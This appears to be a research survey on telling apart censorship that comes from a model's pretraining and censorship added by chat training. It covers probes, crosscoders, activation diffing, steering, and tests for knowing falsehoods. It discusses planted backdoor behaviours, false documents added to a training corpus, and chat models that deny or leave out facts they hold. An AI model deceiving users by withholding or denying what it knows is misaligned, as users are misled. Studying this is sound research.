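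After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the effect is clearly larger than chance. The other two kinds of text also made the model's answers more favourable to the government, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and cited "people's democracy". The version trained on other state-controlled news also answered no but described a hybrid system, and the version trained on general web pages answered yes.

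The 80% is a share of comparisons, so it doesn't measure how far the answers moved. A model whose every answer became slightly more favorable to Beijing would score close to 100%. The answers about autocracy suggest some changes were large, but they are only one example.

All the tested models were chat models, including the one Waight and colleagues call the "base model". The experiment still isolates the effect of pretraining, because the chat tuning was the same for every version. This is the reverse of comparing a base checkpoint with its chat checkpoint, where the pretraining is the same and the later training differs. The experiment also suggests that ordinary instruction tuning in English doesn't remove a leaning that came from pretraining.

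The effect also appeared in other languages. It was strongest in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing systems share many tokens with Simplified Chinese, and weaker in Korean. Testing a Chinese base checkpoint only in English could therefore miss much of the framing that a test in Chinese would find.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same number of articles would have in an ordinary corpus. Llama 2's earlier training data contained little Chinese text to offset them, and the articles came last, when text has more influence than it does early in training. Waight and colleagues also trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. They present the result as a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. They did repeat it with the newer Llama 3.1.

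Nobody seems to have published results for the base checkpoints. A researcher could give them unfinished sentences about Chinese institutions and score the continuations, which would show how much of the leaning is visible before any chat training.

### The same question in two Chinese scripts

Ahmed and colleagues use the term "censorship bias" for the effect of training a model on text that has survived censorship, including self-censorship. The model is less likely to express views that censors routinely remove. They looked for this bias by comparing answers to prompts in Simplified characters, used in mainland China, with answers to the same prompts in Traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The wording and grammar were the same in both scripts, which avoids most translation problems.

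The study tested seven Western chat models between November 2024 and January 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, and Llama 3.2. It prompted each model with "Tell me about" followed by each of 1,147 sensitive subjects, ten times per script. The subjects included 582 keywords from Chinese blocklists and the names of 500 political prisoners. Another 491 random nouns served as controls.

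The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise censored writing, using 587,819 Baidu Baike articles as censored examples and Chinese Wikipedia articles as uncensored ones. It correctly labelled 99.98% of unseen articles from the two encyclopedias and 91% of news articles. Among the news articles, it labelled 93% of those from Chinese state media as censored and 87% of those from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored. The lower accuracy on news suggests that the classifier partly learned the encyclopedias' house styles, though it clearly also learned something more general.

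Before scoring the answers, the researchers converted them all to Simplified characters. They also used a separate program to measure how opinionated each answer was, because they expected censorship to make text more neutral. The table shows whether the difference between the scripts was statistically significant in the direction they predicted.

| Model | Closer to censored text in Simplified: sensitive subjects | Same: random nouns | Less opinionated in Simplified: sensitive subjects | Same: random nouns |
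|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o Mini | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | No | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | No | No | No |

The classifier found the expected difference in four models, but for Llama it found the same difference on random nouns, so something other than politics must explain at least part of it. The classifier may have responded to vocabulary, since converting the characters doesn't replace Taiwanese words with mainland ones. The Claude models showed the opposite pattern, with many of their Traditional answers resembling censored text but almost none of their Simplified ones.

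The evidence is therefore strongest for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models, but even there it's weaker than it looks in the table. A significant result on sensitive subjects and an insignificant one on nouns don't prove that the two differ, especially when there were fewer than half as many nouns as sensitive subjects. A direct test would subtract the gap on nouns from the gap on sensitive subjects, just as the added effect subtracts control prompts.

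Refusal counts would have been misleading here. Five of the seven models refused more often in Traditional characters than in Simplified, and the totals were 9,835 and 7,850 refusals. The largest group of refusals concerned sexual terms from the blocklists, so ordinary safety training probably explains many of them.

Counting refusals misses fluent answers that leave out facts. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about Tiananmen Square in Simplified characters, it gave the square's area, described the ceremonies held there and mentioned the student protests of 1989. When they asked in Traditional characters, it added that the authorities had used troops against the demonstration and caused many casualties. Since the same system could produce this information, its omission in one script is poor evidence of a knowledge gap.

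Waight and colleagues found a similar difference between Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated to hide the original language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects. The study also covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. In those with a less free press, commercial models tended to favour the government more in the local language.

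These results fit the theory that state media in the corpus affects a model's answers. But these were chat models too, and their developers may have tuned them differently in different languages. Ahmed and colleagues also acknowledge that the two scripts reflect cultural differences as well as censorship. Testing a base checkpoint would rule out differences in chat tuning, but not cultural differences. If its answers in Simplified characters favoured Beijing as much as its chat checkpoint's did, later training would be an unlikely cause.

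### What removal from the corpus looks like

Testers need to know what a real knowledge gap looks like, and the best way to find out is to create one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full corpus and others on copies without text about biology relevant to biological weapons. Their subject wasn't political, but they knew exactly what they had removed, whereas outsiders don't know what has been removed from a Chinese corpus. They also list smaller filtering experiments by other researchers, mostly on toxic or harmful text.

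The strictest filter dropped any document that contained at least two entries from a list of technical terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main pretraining stage and 9.36% from a final stage of 50 billion tokens that included instructional text. The models had no formal chat tuning, so they are closer to base checkpoints than any model in the studies of state media.

The researchers tested whether filtering had removed the knowledge using WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology related to biological weapons. In one version, they scored the probability of each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of other subjects and of common sense, the filtered models did about as well as the model trained on unfiltered data.

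When the researchers showed the models all the options at once, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one, but the gap was smaller. The filtered models may have learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing at random among four options. The researchers therefore dropped questions from this version of the test if three other models could answer them from the options alone.

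In another test, the filtered models answered questions about biology papers well when the prompt included a summary of the paper. So the filtering had removed facts without damaging the models' ability to read about the subject. Likewise, a censored model whose training data left out a dissident should be able to answer questions about him after reading a paragraph about him. If it still refuses, the missing data doesn't explain the refusal.

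O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a later training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Both methods gave low scores at first. The researchers then trained the models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to the removed biology. The model with circuit breaking soon recovered its knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Even 305 million tokens of text on the removed subject restored the filtered models' knowledge only slowly.

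If a missing fact returns after unrelated training, it was in the weights and earlier training had suppressed it. If it doesn't return, the model more likely never learned it, although stronger suppression might also survive that training.

The researchers also added false documents about biology to the training text, expecting them to reduce the models' knowledge further. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and scores often rose. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. An official account of Tiananmen might have a similar effect, since even a text that denies the killings would teach the model about the place, the date and the dispute. Adding official text therefore shouldn't be expected to create the same kind of gap as deleting all text on the subject.

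Political censorship is unlikely to produce gaps as clean as those in *Deep Ignorance*. Text on a technical subject is fairly easy to find by its vocabulary, whereas a famous protest comes up in memoirs, film reviews and foreign news, in many languages. A complete gap is more plausible for a little-known prisoner or a local strike than for Tiananmen.

### Telling a missing fact from a withheld one

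Token probabilities can help show whether a model lacks a fact or has learned not to give it, and the base checkpoint is the best place to start checking them.

The simplest test compares a true completion with a false one. The prompt might be "In 1989, the army cleared the protesters from Tiananmen Square in the month of", followed by "June" or "May". May is a plausible false answer because the government declared martial law that month. The numbers below are invented. The last column uses an uncensored event that gets about as much coverage.

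| Invented model | Base checkpoint: June / May | Chat checkpoint: June / May | Base checkpoint, control event: true / false month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 / 0.02 | 0.003 / 0.0002 | 0.28 / 0.02 |
| B | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.0006 / 0.0005 | 0.28 / 0.02 |
| C | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.0006 / 0.0005 | 0.07 / 0.06 |

All three chat checkpoints would look the same to a user, because each gives almost no probability to either month and would probably refuse. In model A, both the base and chat checkpoints favour the true month by 15 to 1. Chat training made the answer a hundred times less likely but left that ratio unchanged, so it suppressed the fact without removing it from the model.

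Model B gets the date of the control event right but hardly distinguishes between the months for Tiananmen, which suggests a gap specific to the censored event. Model C gets both dates wrong, so its error on Tiananmen isn't evidence of censorship.

One date is far too little for a real test, which would need dozens of facts, with several wordings and false alternatives for each. As with yes-or-no questions, the tester should report the probabilities as well as the ratio.

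Answers of several words need an adjustment because every extra token usually lowers the total probability. The usual solution is to average over the tokens:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model favours the true answer if its score is higher than the false one's. O'Brien and colleagues corrected for length in much the same way. Even with this correction, a false answer may score higher because it uses a more common phrase. Testers can check for this by scoring the same answers after a prompt that doesn't mention the event.

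#### Recall and recognition

A model may recognise a fact it can't recall. Asking "Who was Wei Jingsheng?" tests recall, while asking the model to choose between four descriptions of him tests recognition. Recall is harder because the model has to find the right answer among everything it might write. If a base checkpoint fails at recall but answers many recognition questions about him correctly, its corpus probably contained some information about him, though perhaps very little.

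In a recognition test, a model can often choose the true option for reasons unrelated to the fact being tested. That option may be the longest or the only one written in natural language. A checkpoint trained on state media may also choose a description of Wei for its style if it is the only one that sounds like state media. All four options should therefore have a similar length and a neutral tone, and scoring each separately prevents the model from comparing them.

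Another useful check is to put the fact in the prompt. If a model still can't answer after reading a paragraph that contains the answer, the problem is the question format, its reading ability or a learned refusal, and the test can't show what its corpus lacked.

#### Removing the pressure to lie

A chat checkpoint may also state something false instead of refusing. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, propose a test for whether a model does this knowingly. Suppose a prompt contains pressure that leads the model to deny a fact. If the smallest change that removes the pressure makes the model state the fact with high probability, they count the model as believing the fact and its earlier denial as a knowing falsehood.

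For example, a chat checkpoint might claim that nobody died in Beijing in June 1989 when its system prompt says it works for a Chinese company, but estimate the number of deaths when the tester removes that sentence from the prompt. The first answer would then be withholding information the model has. The method is less useful for omissions, and Hollinsworth and colleagues don't try to detect statements that are misleading but true.

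If the true answer appears, the model has the fact, but a missing answer doesn't show that the model lacks it, because the tester may have failed to remove the pressure not to give it. Chat training can build that pressure into the weights, where changing the system prompt won't remove it, which is another reason to test the base checkpoint.

Hollinsworth and colleagues treat a model as believing a fact if its training required it to learn that fact, and they assume that well-known facts meet this condition. A tester can't assume the same for a Chinese model and an event that censors remove from the web, because the test is supposed to find out whether the training text included that event.

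### Matching facts by how often they appear

Even a model trained on uncensored text makes many factual errors, especially if it is small. For example, no biology had been removed from the corpus of the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, but when its training ended, it could answer only about half of the WMDP-Bio questions, barely better than choosing the longest answer. Someone who tested this model without knowing its history might have mistaken its errors for the result of censorship.

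Control facts reveal this kind of ordinary ignorance only if the model had about as much chance to learn them as the facts being tested. A model usually learns a fact better if its corpus repeats it often, so testers can count how often each fact appears in a large open corpus in the test language and choose controls with similar counts. Ko counted political terms in web text in a similar way.

The corpus used to count mentions of each topic changes what the comparison measures. Suppose a protest appears 5,000 times in Chinese text from outside the mainland but only 50 times in the model's own corpus, because censors deleted the rest. Controls that appear 5,000 times in both would show the full effect of the deletion. Controls that appear 50 times in the model's corpus would hide that effect, because the model would have been trained on just as little text about them. They would show whether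 the model does worse on the protest than on other topics that are equally rare in its corpus.

The count used to search for missing knowledge should therefore come from text that Chinese censors don't control, such as Chinese Wikipedia or newspapers from Taiwan. An open web corpus such as CulturaX is less suitable because it includes a lot of mainland text and so has some of the same gaps. Even without censorship, Taiwanese newspapers would write more about Taiwanese politics than mainland newspapers would, so controls should also come from subjects of similar interest to readers in both places.

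Comparing models of different sizes can provide another check. If a developer publishes base checkpoints with 2 billion, 9 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on similar text, the larger ones should score higher on the control facts. If they also score higher on the censored facts, the small model's errors probably came from its limited capacity. If scores improve on the control facts but stay near chance on the censored ones, the corpus is the more likely cause. This assumes the developer used the same filters for every size, which outsiders can rarely confirm.

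### Facts that appear only in the chat checkpoint

Sometimes the base checkpoint gets a censored fact wrong and the chat checkpoint gets it right. The model may have learned the fact in training after the base checkpoint, perhaps from example answers that another chat model wrote. These answers needn't be about politics, since a translation exercise or a list of historical dates could contain the fact.

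The other explanation is that the base checkpoint had already learned the fact, but the prompt failed to bring it out. This is common enough that a tester should check for it first, by repeating the question as an unfinished sentence and with worked examples, and by comparing the probabilities of true and false completions. If the base checkpoint strongly favours the true answer over several false alternatives on any of these tests, later data isn't needed to explain the chat checkpoint's success.

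If the base checkpoint stays near chance on the censored facts but does well on matched controls in the same format, later data is the better explanation for the chat model's knowledge of those facts. A model can learn a single date from far less text than it needs to relearn a whole technical field, which is what the filter removed in *Deep Ignorance* and the model couldn't quickly recover with 305 million tokens. Chat training is therefore more likely to have taught the model one or two isolated facts than a full account of a protest movement it had never encountered.

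## What differs inside the two checkpoints on sensitive questions?

A model processes the whole question before it writes the first word of an answer, and anyone with the weights can record this processing. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each one. A tester can give the same question to a base checkpoint and its chat checkpoint and compare their activations before either answers.

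Measuring activations removes part of the prompt-format problem, because a base checkpoint has to process a question even if it then drifts away from it instead of answering. The format still matters, since the activations at the end of a prompt depend on everything before them, including any chat markers.

Activations can also contain information that a model's answers don't show. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to name the party of the author of each of 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, and it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes only the activations as input. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe scored the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time. The two figures measure different things, and many of the tweets weren't partisan, but the activations still held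 more information about party than the answers did.

Differences between the two checkpoints are hard to interpret because chat training changes a model's activations on almost every prompt, including questions about baking. A difference on questions about Tiananmen is weak evidence of censorship until the tester has accounted for this general change.

### Tuning a base checkpoint to imitate its chat version

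*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, describes a way to first train away the general differences between the checkpoints. To search for censorship, the researchers run the chat checkpoint on several thousand ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and record its activations at every layer. They then tune the base checkpoint until its activations on those prompts are as close as possible to the recorded ones. The tuned copy, called the reference, has learned how the chat checkpoint processes everyday requests but has had little chance to learn how it processes rare subjects.

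Next, the researchers give new prompts to the reference and the chat checkpoint and add up the remaining difference over all the layers:

distance = Σ ‖reference activations at layer l − chat activations at layer l‖

They also calculate a second score from the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which ignores their overall size. Both scores use the last token of the prompt.

The test prompts were in English, in 518 groups of ten, with one subject per group. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them to cover ordinary requests, plus a few groups that the researchers specified because they were close to a behaviour under study. To compare groups, the researchers used z-scores:

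z = (group average − average for harmless prompts) / standard deviation for harmless prompts

A group with a z-score above about 1.6 is in the top 5%. The near-miss prompts in the table cover related subjects that shouldn't trigger the behaviour.

| Model and prompts | z by distance | z by cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, sensitive Chinese politics | +4.33 | +5.01 |
| Qwen2.5, near-miss prompts | −0.61 | −0.25 |
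| DeepSeek, sensitive Chinese politics | +1.76 | +0.85 |
| DeepSeek, near-miss prompts | +0.41 | −0.27 |

Sensitive Chinese politics stood out clearly for Qwen2.5, and a related subject didn't produce the same effect. The DeepSeek result is much weaker. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 20 of the 518 groups would reach +1.76 by chance and about 100 would reach +0.85, so a tester who didn't already suspect censorship would have had no reason to pick out this group.

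A z-score measures how unusual a difference is, not how large. An appendix gives a lower cosine score for Qwen, +3.60, based on an average cosine difference of 0.00476 and a standard deviation of 0.00106. The China group's difference was therefore about 0.0086, less than twice the average. The researchers also trained a Qwen model to quote Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter, and its cosine score was +204.

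As a control, the researchers applied the same procedure to the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The China group scored below average, so turning a base model into an assistant doesn't automatically produce the effect. But this is only one pair, and Llama 2 is an American model trained on very little Chinese text. A Chinese model that seldom refuses political questions would have been a more demanding control.

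The method is well suited to finding changes made after the base checkpoint. If pretraining had introduced official framing and chat training had left it unchanged, both models would have it and it would not add to the score. The result for Qwen therefore suggests that the change came from post-training. But the score measures only the size of a change, not its direction, so the tester still has to read the answers to tell whether the chat checkpoint became franker or more guarded about China.

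The score could also understate the change. WildChat contains conversations in many languages, and the researchers didn't filter them. If some are about Tiananmen or Xinjiang, the reference would have learned part of the chat checkpoint's special treatment of those subjects, and the remaining difference would be smaller. The score could also miss part of the change because all the test prompts were in English, and several Chinese models give more guarded answers in Chinese.

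#### Which checkpoints were compared?

The paper is inconsistent about whether the models it tested were base models. One appendix has "base models" in its heading and introduces the two Chinese models as base checkpoints without instruction tuning. It then describes tuning a Qwen base model to match the instruct model, and a later appendix names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the model under test. According to the limitations section, the second model in the censorship tests was from the same family as the model under test but wasn't its ancestor.

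For Qwen, the researchers most likely tuned a base checkpoint to match the chat checkpoint, since the Llama control and their conclusion about post-training both depend on this. For DeepSeek, the appendix lists only the 7B base checkpoint. If they tested that model, the result doesn't show what chat training added.

One appendix also includes a "high confidence" claim that somebody deliberately trained the behaviour in. This contradicts the paper's caveat that such a comparison can't establish intent, and the evidence supports the caveat.

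The choice of second model affects the scores a good deal. When the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B in place of a Qwen model to examine two Qwen models with planted behaviours, the cosine scores fell from +10.4 to +3.0 and from +7.7 to +4.0. A censorship signal that starts at +5 could easily disappear after a similar drop. The model's own base checkpoint is the natural choice if the developer has published it.

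### Political features before and after chat training

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the base and chat versions of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on American politics. Both received the same 84 prompts, which were unfinished sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be", with others on history, science and cooking. Tam converted the activations at layer 18 into a single number using the probe from *The Amplifying Mirror*:

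partisan score = h · ω

Here h is the list of 4,096 activations and ω is the probe's list of weights. The dot means multiplying each activation by its matching weight and adding up the results. Positive scores are on the Republican side and negative ones on the Democratic side.

The base checkpoint's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the chat checkpoint's from −0.01 to 0.39. The text changed similarly. The base checkpoint completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of the Foundation, a conservative think tank, while the chat checkpoint identified the Foundation as conservative and listed its positions.

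Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, which broke the activations down into 32,768 features. Each feature is a direction in the activations that ideally corresponds to one recognisable idea or style. Tam read the tweets that activated the most partisan features and found five that reflected policy arguments, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some of these five were active in the base checkpoint on a few of the 84 prompts, but all five were at zero in the chat checkpoint on every prompt.

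The last test was steering, which means adding a feature to the activations while the model generates text. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base checkpoint called federal diversity programs "a joke", but the chat checkpoint still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that chat training left the partisan structure in place and cut its connection to the output.

If this is right, it matters for censorship, because a chat checkpoint could still have a leaning that doesn't show in its answers. But several details of the study weaken the conclusion.

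Tam probably fitted the feature dictionary in *The Neutral Mask* to the chat checkpoint. The paper doesn't name the checkpoint, but it says the dictionary was trained on activations from the same congressional tweets, and *The Amplifying Mirror* had collected those activations from the chat checkpoint. In that case, the five policy features must have been active in the chat checkpoint while it processed the tweets, because Tam identified them by that activity. Their zero activation on 84 short prompts would show only that those prompts didn't activate them. If Tam fitted the dictionary to the base checkpoint instead, the zeros could mean that the dictionary describes the chat checkpoint poorly.

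The probe has a similar problem because Tam trained it on the chat checkpoint. Tam warns that the base checkpoint's scores shouldn't be read as Republican or Democratic without a probe trained on that checkpoint. The narrower range is therefore easier to defend than any claim about the base checkpoint's political leaning.

Even the narrower range could partly come from the prompt format. The chat checkpoint often restarted the sentence instead of continuing it, which suggests that it received the prompts in its chat template. If Tam read the activations at the last token, as in the earlier study, the chat checkpoint's last token would have been the same template marker on every prompt, while the base checkpoint's would have been a different word each time. Activations would probably vary less at an identical marker, whatever chat training had done. A study of a Chinese pair could avoid this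 by giving both checkpoints the same plain text and measuring at the same word.

The steering result doesn't depend on where Tam measured the scores, but it covers only two policy features and 12 prompts. In Tam's earlier study, pushing the same chat checkpoint along the whole partisan direction did change the text. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise of universal coverage when pushed one way and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed the other. So chat training seems to have made the model resistant to steering with single features at the strengths tested, without fully disconnecting its partisan structure from its answers.

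The neutral answers also seem to conflict with Aldahoul and colleagues' finding that chat training moved Llama and two other models towards the Democratic end. Tam attributes the conflict to the type of question. A survey that allows only "support" or "oppose" forces the model to take a side, while an unfinished sentence lets it list arguments for each, so the two results could both be correct.

### Features found in only one of two models

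Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for features that a Chinese model has and an American one lacks. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models at once. Each feature has a direction in model A and a direction in model B, and the length of a direction shows how much the feature contributes to that model. The usual way to find a feature that belongs mainly to A is to calculate

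share of A = length in A / (length in A + length in B)

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means it is specific to A. In practice, training tends to produce shared features, and the value never quite reaches 1. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary's 131,072 features in advance, reserving 5% for each model and letting both use the remaining 90%. The crosscoder can't use a reserved feature to reconstruct the other model's activations, so the feature's length for that other model is exactly zero.

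The researchers trained the crosscoder on the middle layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B as both processed the same text, half from the web and half from chatbot conversations. Because the two models split text into tokens differently, a program matched up the passages. Claude Opus 4.1 then labelled each feature based on the text that activated it most, and the researchers used steering to test the features whose labels looked concerning.

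One of the features reserved for Qwen3 concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen3 refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made it answer with propaganda, while steering it the other way made its answer more truthful. Across 30 prompts, Claude's ratings of agreement with the Party's position rose and fell with the strength of the steering. Transferring the feature to Llama had almost no effect. On questions about other countries, strengthening the feature made Qwen3 bring up the Party unprompted, so it wasn't a general propaganda feature.

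The same crosscoder had separate features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and the debate over Chinese "debt trap" lending. These narrower features appeared in only some training runs, while the broad one appeared in all of them. Llama had its own feature for American exceptionalism. Most of the reserved features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend the method as a first screen. They were already looking for political features because of earlier work on Chinese models.

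A second crosscoder compared DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. It found another Party-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model, with similar effects. This result is not fully independent of the first, because the DeepSeek model, as its name indicates, is built on Qwen3-8B. The two Chinese models may have inherited the feature from the same pretraining, or each may have acquired it later.

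The crosscoder comparison can't show which training stage produced the features, because Qwen3 and Llama come from different developers and differ in both their pretraining text and their chat training. State media in Qwen3's corpus could produce a Party-alignment feature, and so could training on approved answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. They also point out that when a feature is particular to Qwen3, Llama has no equivalent direction but may still have a concept of the Party's position.

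The obvious next step would be to run a crosscoder on Qwen3's base and chat checkpoints, but the researchers had trouble isolating features with this method on pairs of this kind. A simpler test would be to look in the base checkpoint for the direction already found in the chat checkpoint. If it responds to the same passages there and steering with it changes the continuations, pretraining must have supplied at least part of it. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because chat training could have rotated an existing direction rather than created a new one.

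### Why a perfect probe score proves nothing

The simplest way to look for political censorship inside a model is to train a probe to separate sensitive prompts from harmless ones. Frank did this with nine models, using 24 sensitive prompts, on subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, and 24 matched controls. In every model, the probes separated the two sets perfectly at every layer tested.

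Frank then showed that this score is worthless as evidence. Probes on Qwen3-8B also perfectly separated food from technology, and geography from music. When Frank randomly shuffled the "sensitive" and "control" labels, the probes still reached 100% from the third layer onwards.

The reason is arithmetic. A probe on Qwen3-8B has 4,096 adjustable weights but only 48 prompts to sort. To sort them perfectly, it has to find weights w that satisfy

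w · hᵢ = yᵢ for each prompt i from 1 to 48

where hᵢ is the prompt's list of activations and yᵢ is its label. With 48 equations and 4,096 unknowns, there is almost always a solution, whatever the labels are. Tam's probe doesn't have this problem, because it had far more tweets than weights and Tam scored it on tweets left out of its training.

Testing on unseen prompts is much more informative. Frank trained probes on five of six topics and tested them on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. At each model's best layer, average accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100% across the eight models reported. In a related test with shuffled labels, accuracy on unseen prompts fell to about 50%, as it should. The models therefore represent something that sensitive Chinese topics have in common.

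The best-layer scores are slightly inflated because Frank chose the layer after seeing the results. GLM-4 averaged 78.8% across a range of layers fixed beforehand, compared with 94.8% at its best layer, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini averaged 83.3%, compared with 99.0%. Most of the other models' scores hardly changed.

A probe can detect sensitive topics in a model that doesn't censor them. At its best layer, Phi-4-mini scored higher than DeepSeek's model. The probe also worked on Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model that refused none of the English prompts and only about 6% of the Chinese ones. It should also work on a base checkpoint trained on articles about Tiananmen and Tibet, because those articles have a lot in common. A probe that works on both a base checkpoint and its chat checkpoint would therefore not show that pretraining introduced the censorship.

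### Is the censorship a policy added to intact knowledge?

Frank argues that post-training rarely removes a model's knowledge of sensitive subjects. In this account, recognising a topic is easy, and post-training adds "routing", a learned step that determines whether the model answers, refuses or repeats an official line.

To test this, Frank edited the activations of four chat models while they were running. The edit subtracts a direction v, which is the average difference between activations on sensitive prompts and on controls:

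h′ = h − α (h · v) v

When α is 1, this removes the direction completely. Unlike abliteration, it leaves the weights unchanged.

After the edit, refusals disappeared in all four models. Frank reports that GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini then answered accurately, but the improvement was small because these models had rarely refused before. In another set of tests, their unedited versions refused only five, two and three of 48 prompts, respectively. Human coders classified 32 answers from the three models, and the edit raised the number of accurate answers from 15 to 17 and lowered the number of evasive ones from six to four. This is compatible with the edit revealing knowledge the models already had, but it's weak evidence for it.

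In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, only about 1% of answers were accurate after the edit, while 39% described the wrong event and 20% had the wrong date. The model replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, for example. Frank infers that the political direction in this model is entangled with factual knowledge. But the edit used values of α between 2 and 20, and at 8, the formula removes the direction and then pushes the activations seven times as far the opposite way. Such a large push may have caused some of the errors, so the result doesn't show that Qwen3-8B lacks the facts.

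#### Refusal and official framing in three Qwen generations

Frank also compared the chat versions of three generations of Qwen on 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the answers on Frank's framing scale, where 5 is the most official framing.

| Model | Released | Refusals out of 16 | Average framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
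| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Refusals rose from 6% to 25% between the first and second generations, then fell to 0% in the third. Frank summarises this as a fall from 25% to 0% over three generations while official framing rose to the maximum. With 16 prompts, the fall comes from four answers, and two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short scripted replies that the judge also considered close to refusals. It is safer to conclude that a model can refuse nothing and still give the official line almost every time.

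The trend doesn't show whether pretraining or chat training made the framing stronger. Each generation had new versions of both, and Qwen2.5 models wrote part of the pretraining text for Qwen3.

#### How far to trust AI judges and small samples

The framing scores depend on a judge that Frank found unreliable on this kind of question. In a separate check on 96 answers, Gemini labelled 43 as politically evasive, and a human coder agreed on only 14. The coder considered about half of the other 29 partly factual and roughly a fifth accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 also labelled twice as many answers evasive as the human did. Both AI judges were much better at broad categories, matching the human almost 90% of the time on whether an answer was a refusal, a fabrication or neither.

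If the judge scores incomplete answers as propaganda, all of the Qwen scores could be too high. This error probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the same judge rated answers about comparable Western events as neutral, and human readers found official framing in 94% of the 32 Chinese answers they read from Qwen2.5-7B. But nobody has checked Qwen3.5's perfect scores against human ratings. The errors also might not cancel out when comparing checkpoints, because a base checkpoint writes more of the vague, unfinished text that these judges misclassify.

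Screening with fewer prompts led to larger errors. Frank first screened 46 models with eight prompts on sensitive Chinese topics and eight on parallel Western topics, then repeated the screen with 32 prompts of each kind. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model censored the Chinese topics than the Western ones.

| Model | With 8 prompts | With 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | +88 | +9 |
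| DeepSeek V3-0324 | +75 | −3 |
| MiniMax | +61 | 0 |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 | +74 |

With eight prompts, one changed answer moves a rate by 12.5 percentage points. In the larger screen, 29 of the 38 models with usable results were within 10 points of zero, and four were above 20.

Measurements of activations are just as vulnerable to having too few prompts or unrepresentative ones. Frank compared the political direction in each model with the direction for refusing harmful requests, using a cosine that is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For Yi, eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts gave a cosine of 0.83, which suggested that the model treats politics as dangerous. With 120 pairs, the cosine fell to 0.06. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs, but the result can still be misleading if the political prompts are unrepresentative. GLM-4's cosine at one layer was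 0.93 with one set of political prompts and 0.16 with another.

#### The missing base checkpoints

Frank did not compare any model in the study with its own base checkpoint. The only base checkpoint was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which Frank used for probing but not for the behavioural tests. The claim that post-training installs the routing is therefore an inference from finished chat models.

This inference is reasonable in some cases. GLM-Z1 clearly had the facts about Tiananmen, since it left them out only in Chinese. GLM-Z1 and GLM-4 also come closest to a controlled comparison, because Frank describes them as having the same architecture but different post-training. On the Chinese prompts, GLM-4's answers averaged 1.08 for official framing and GLM-Z1's averaged 3.75. If the two models also share their pretraining, most of that difference must have arisen after it.

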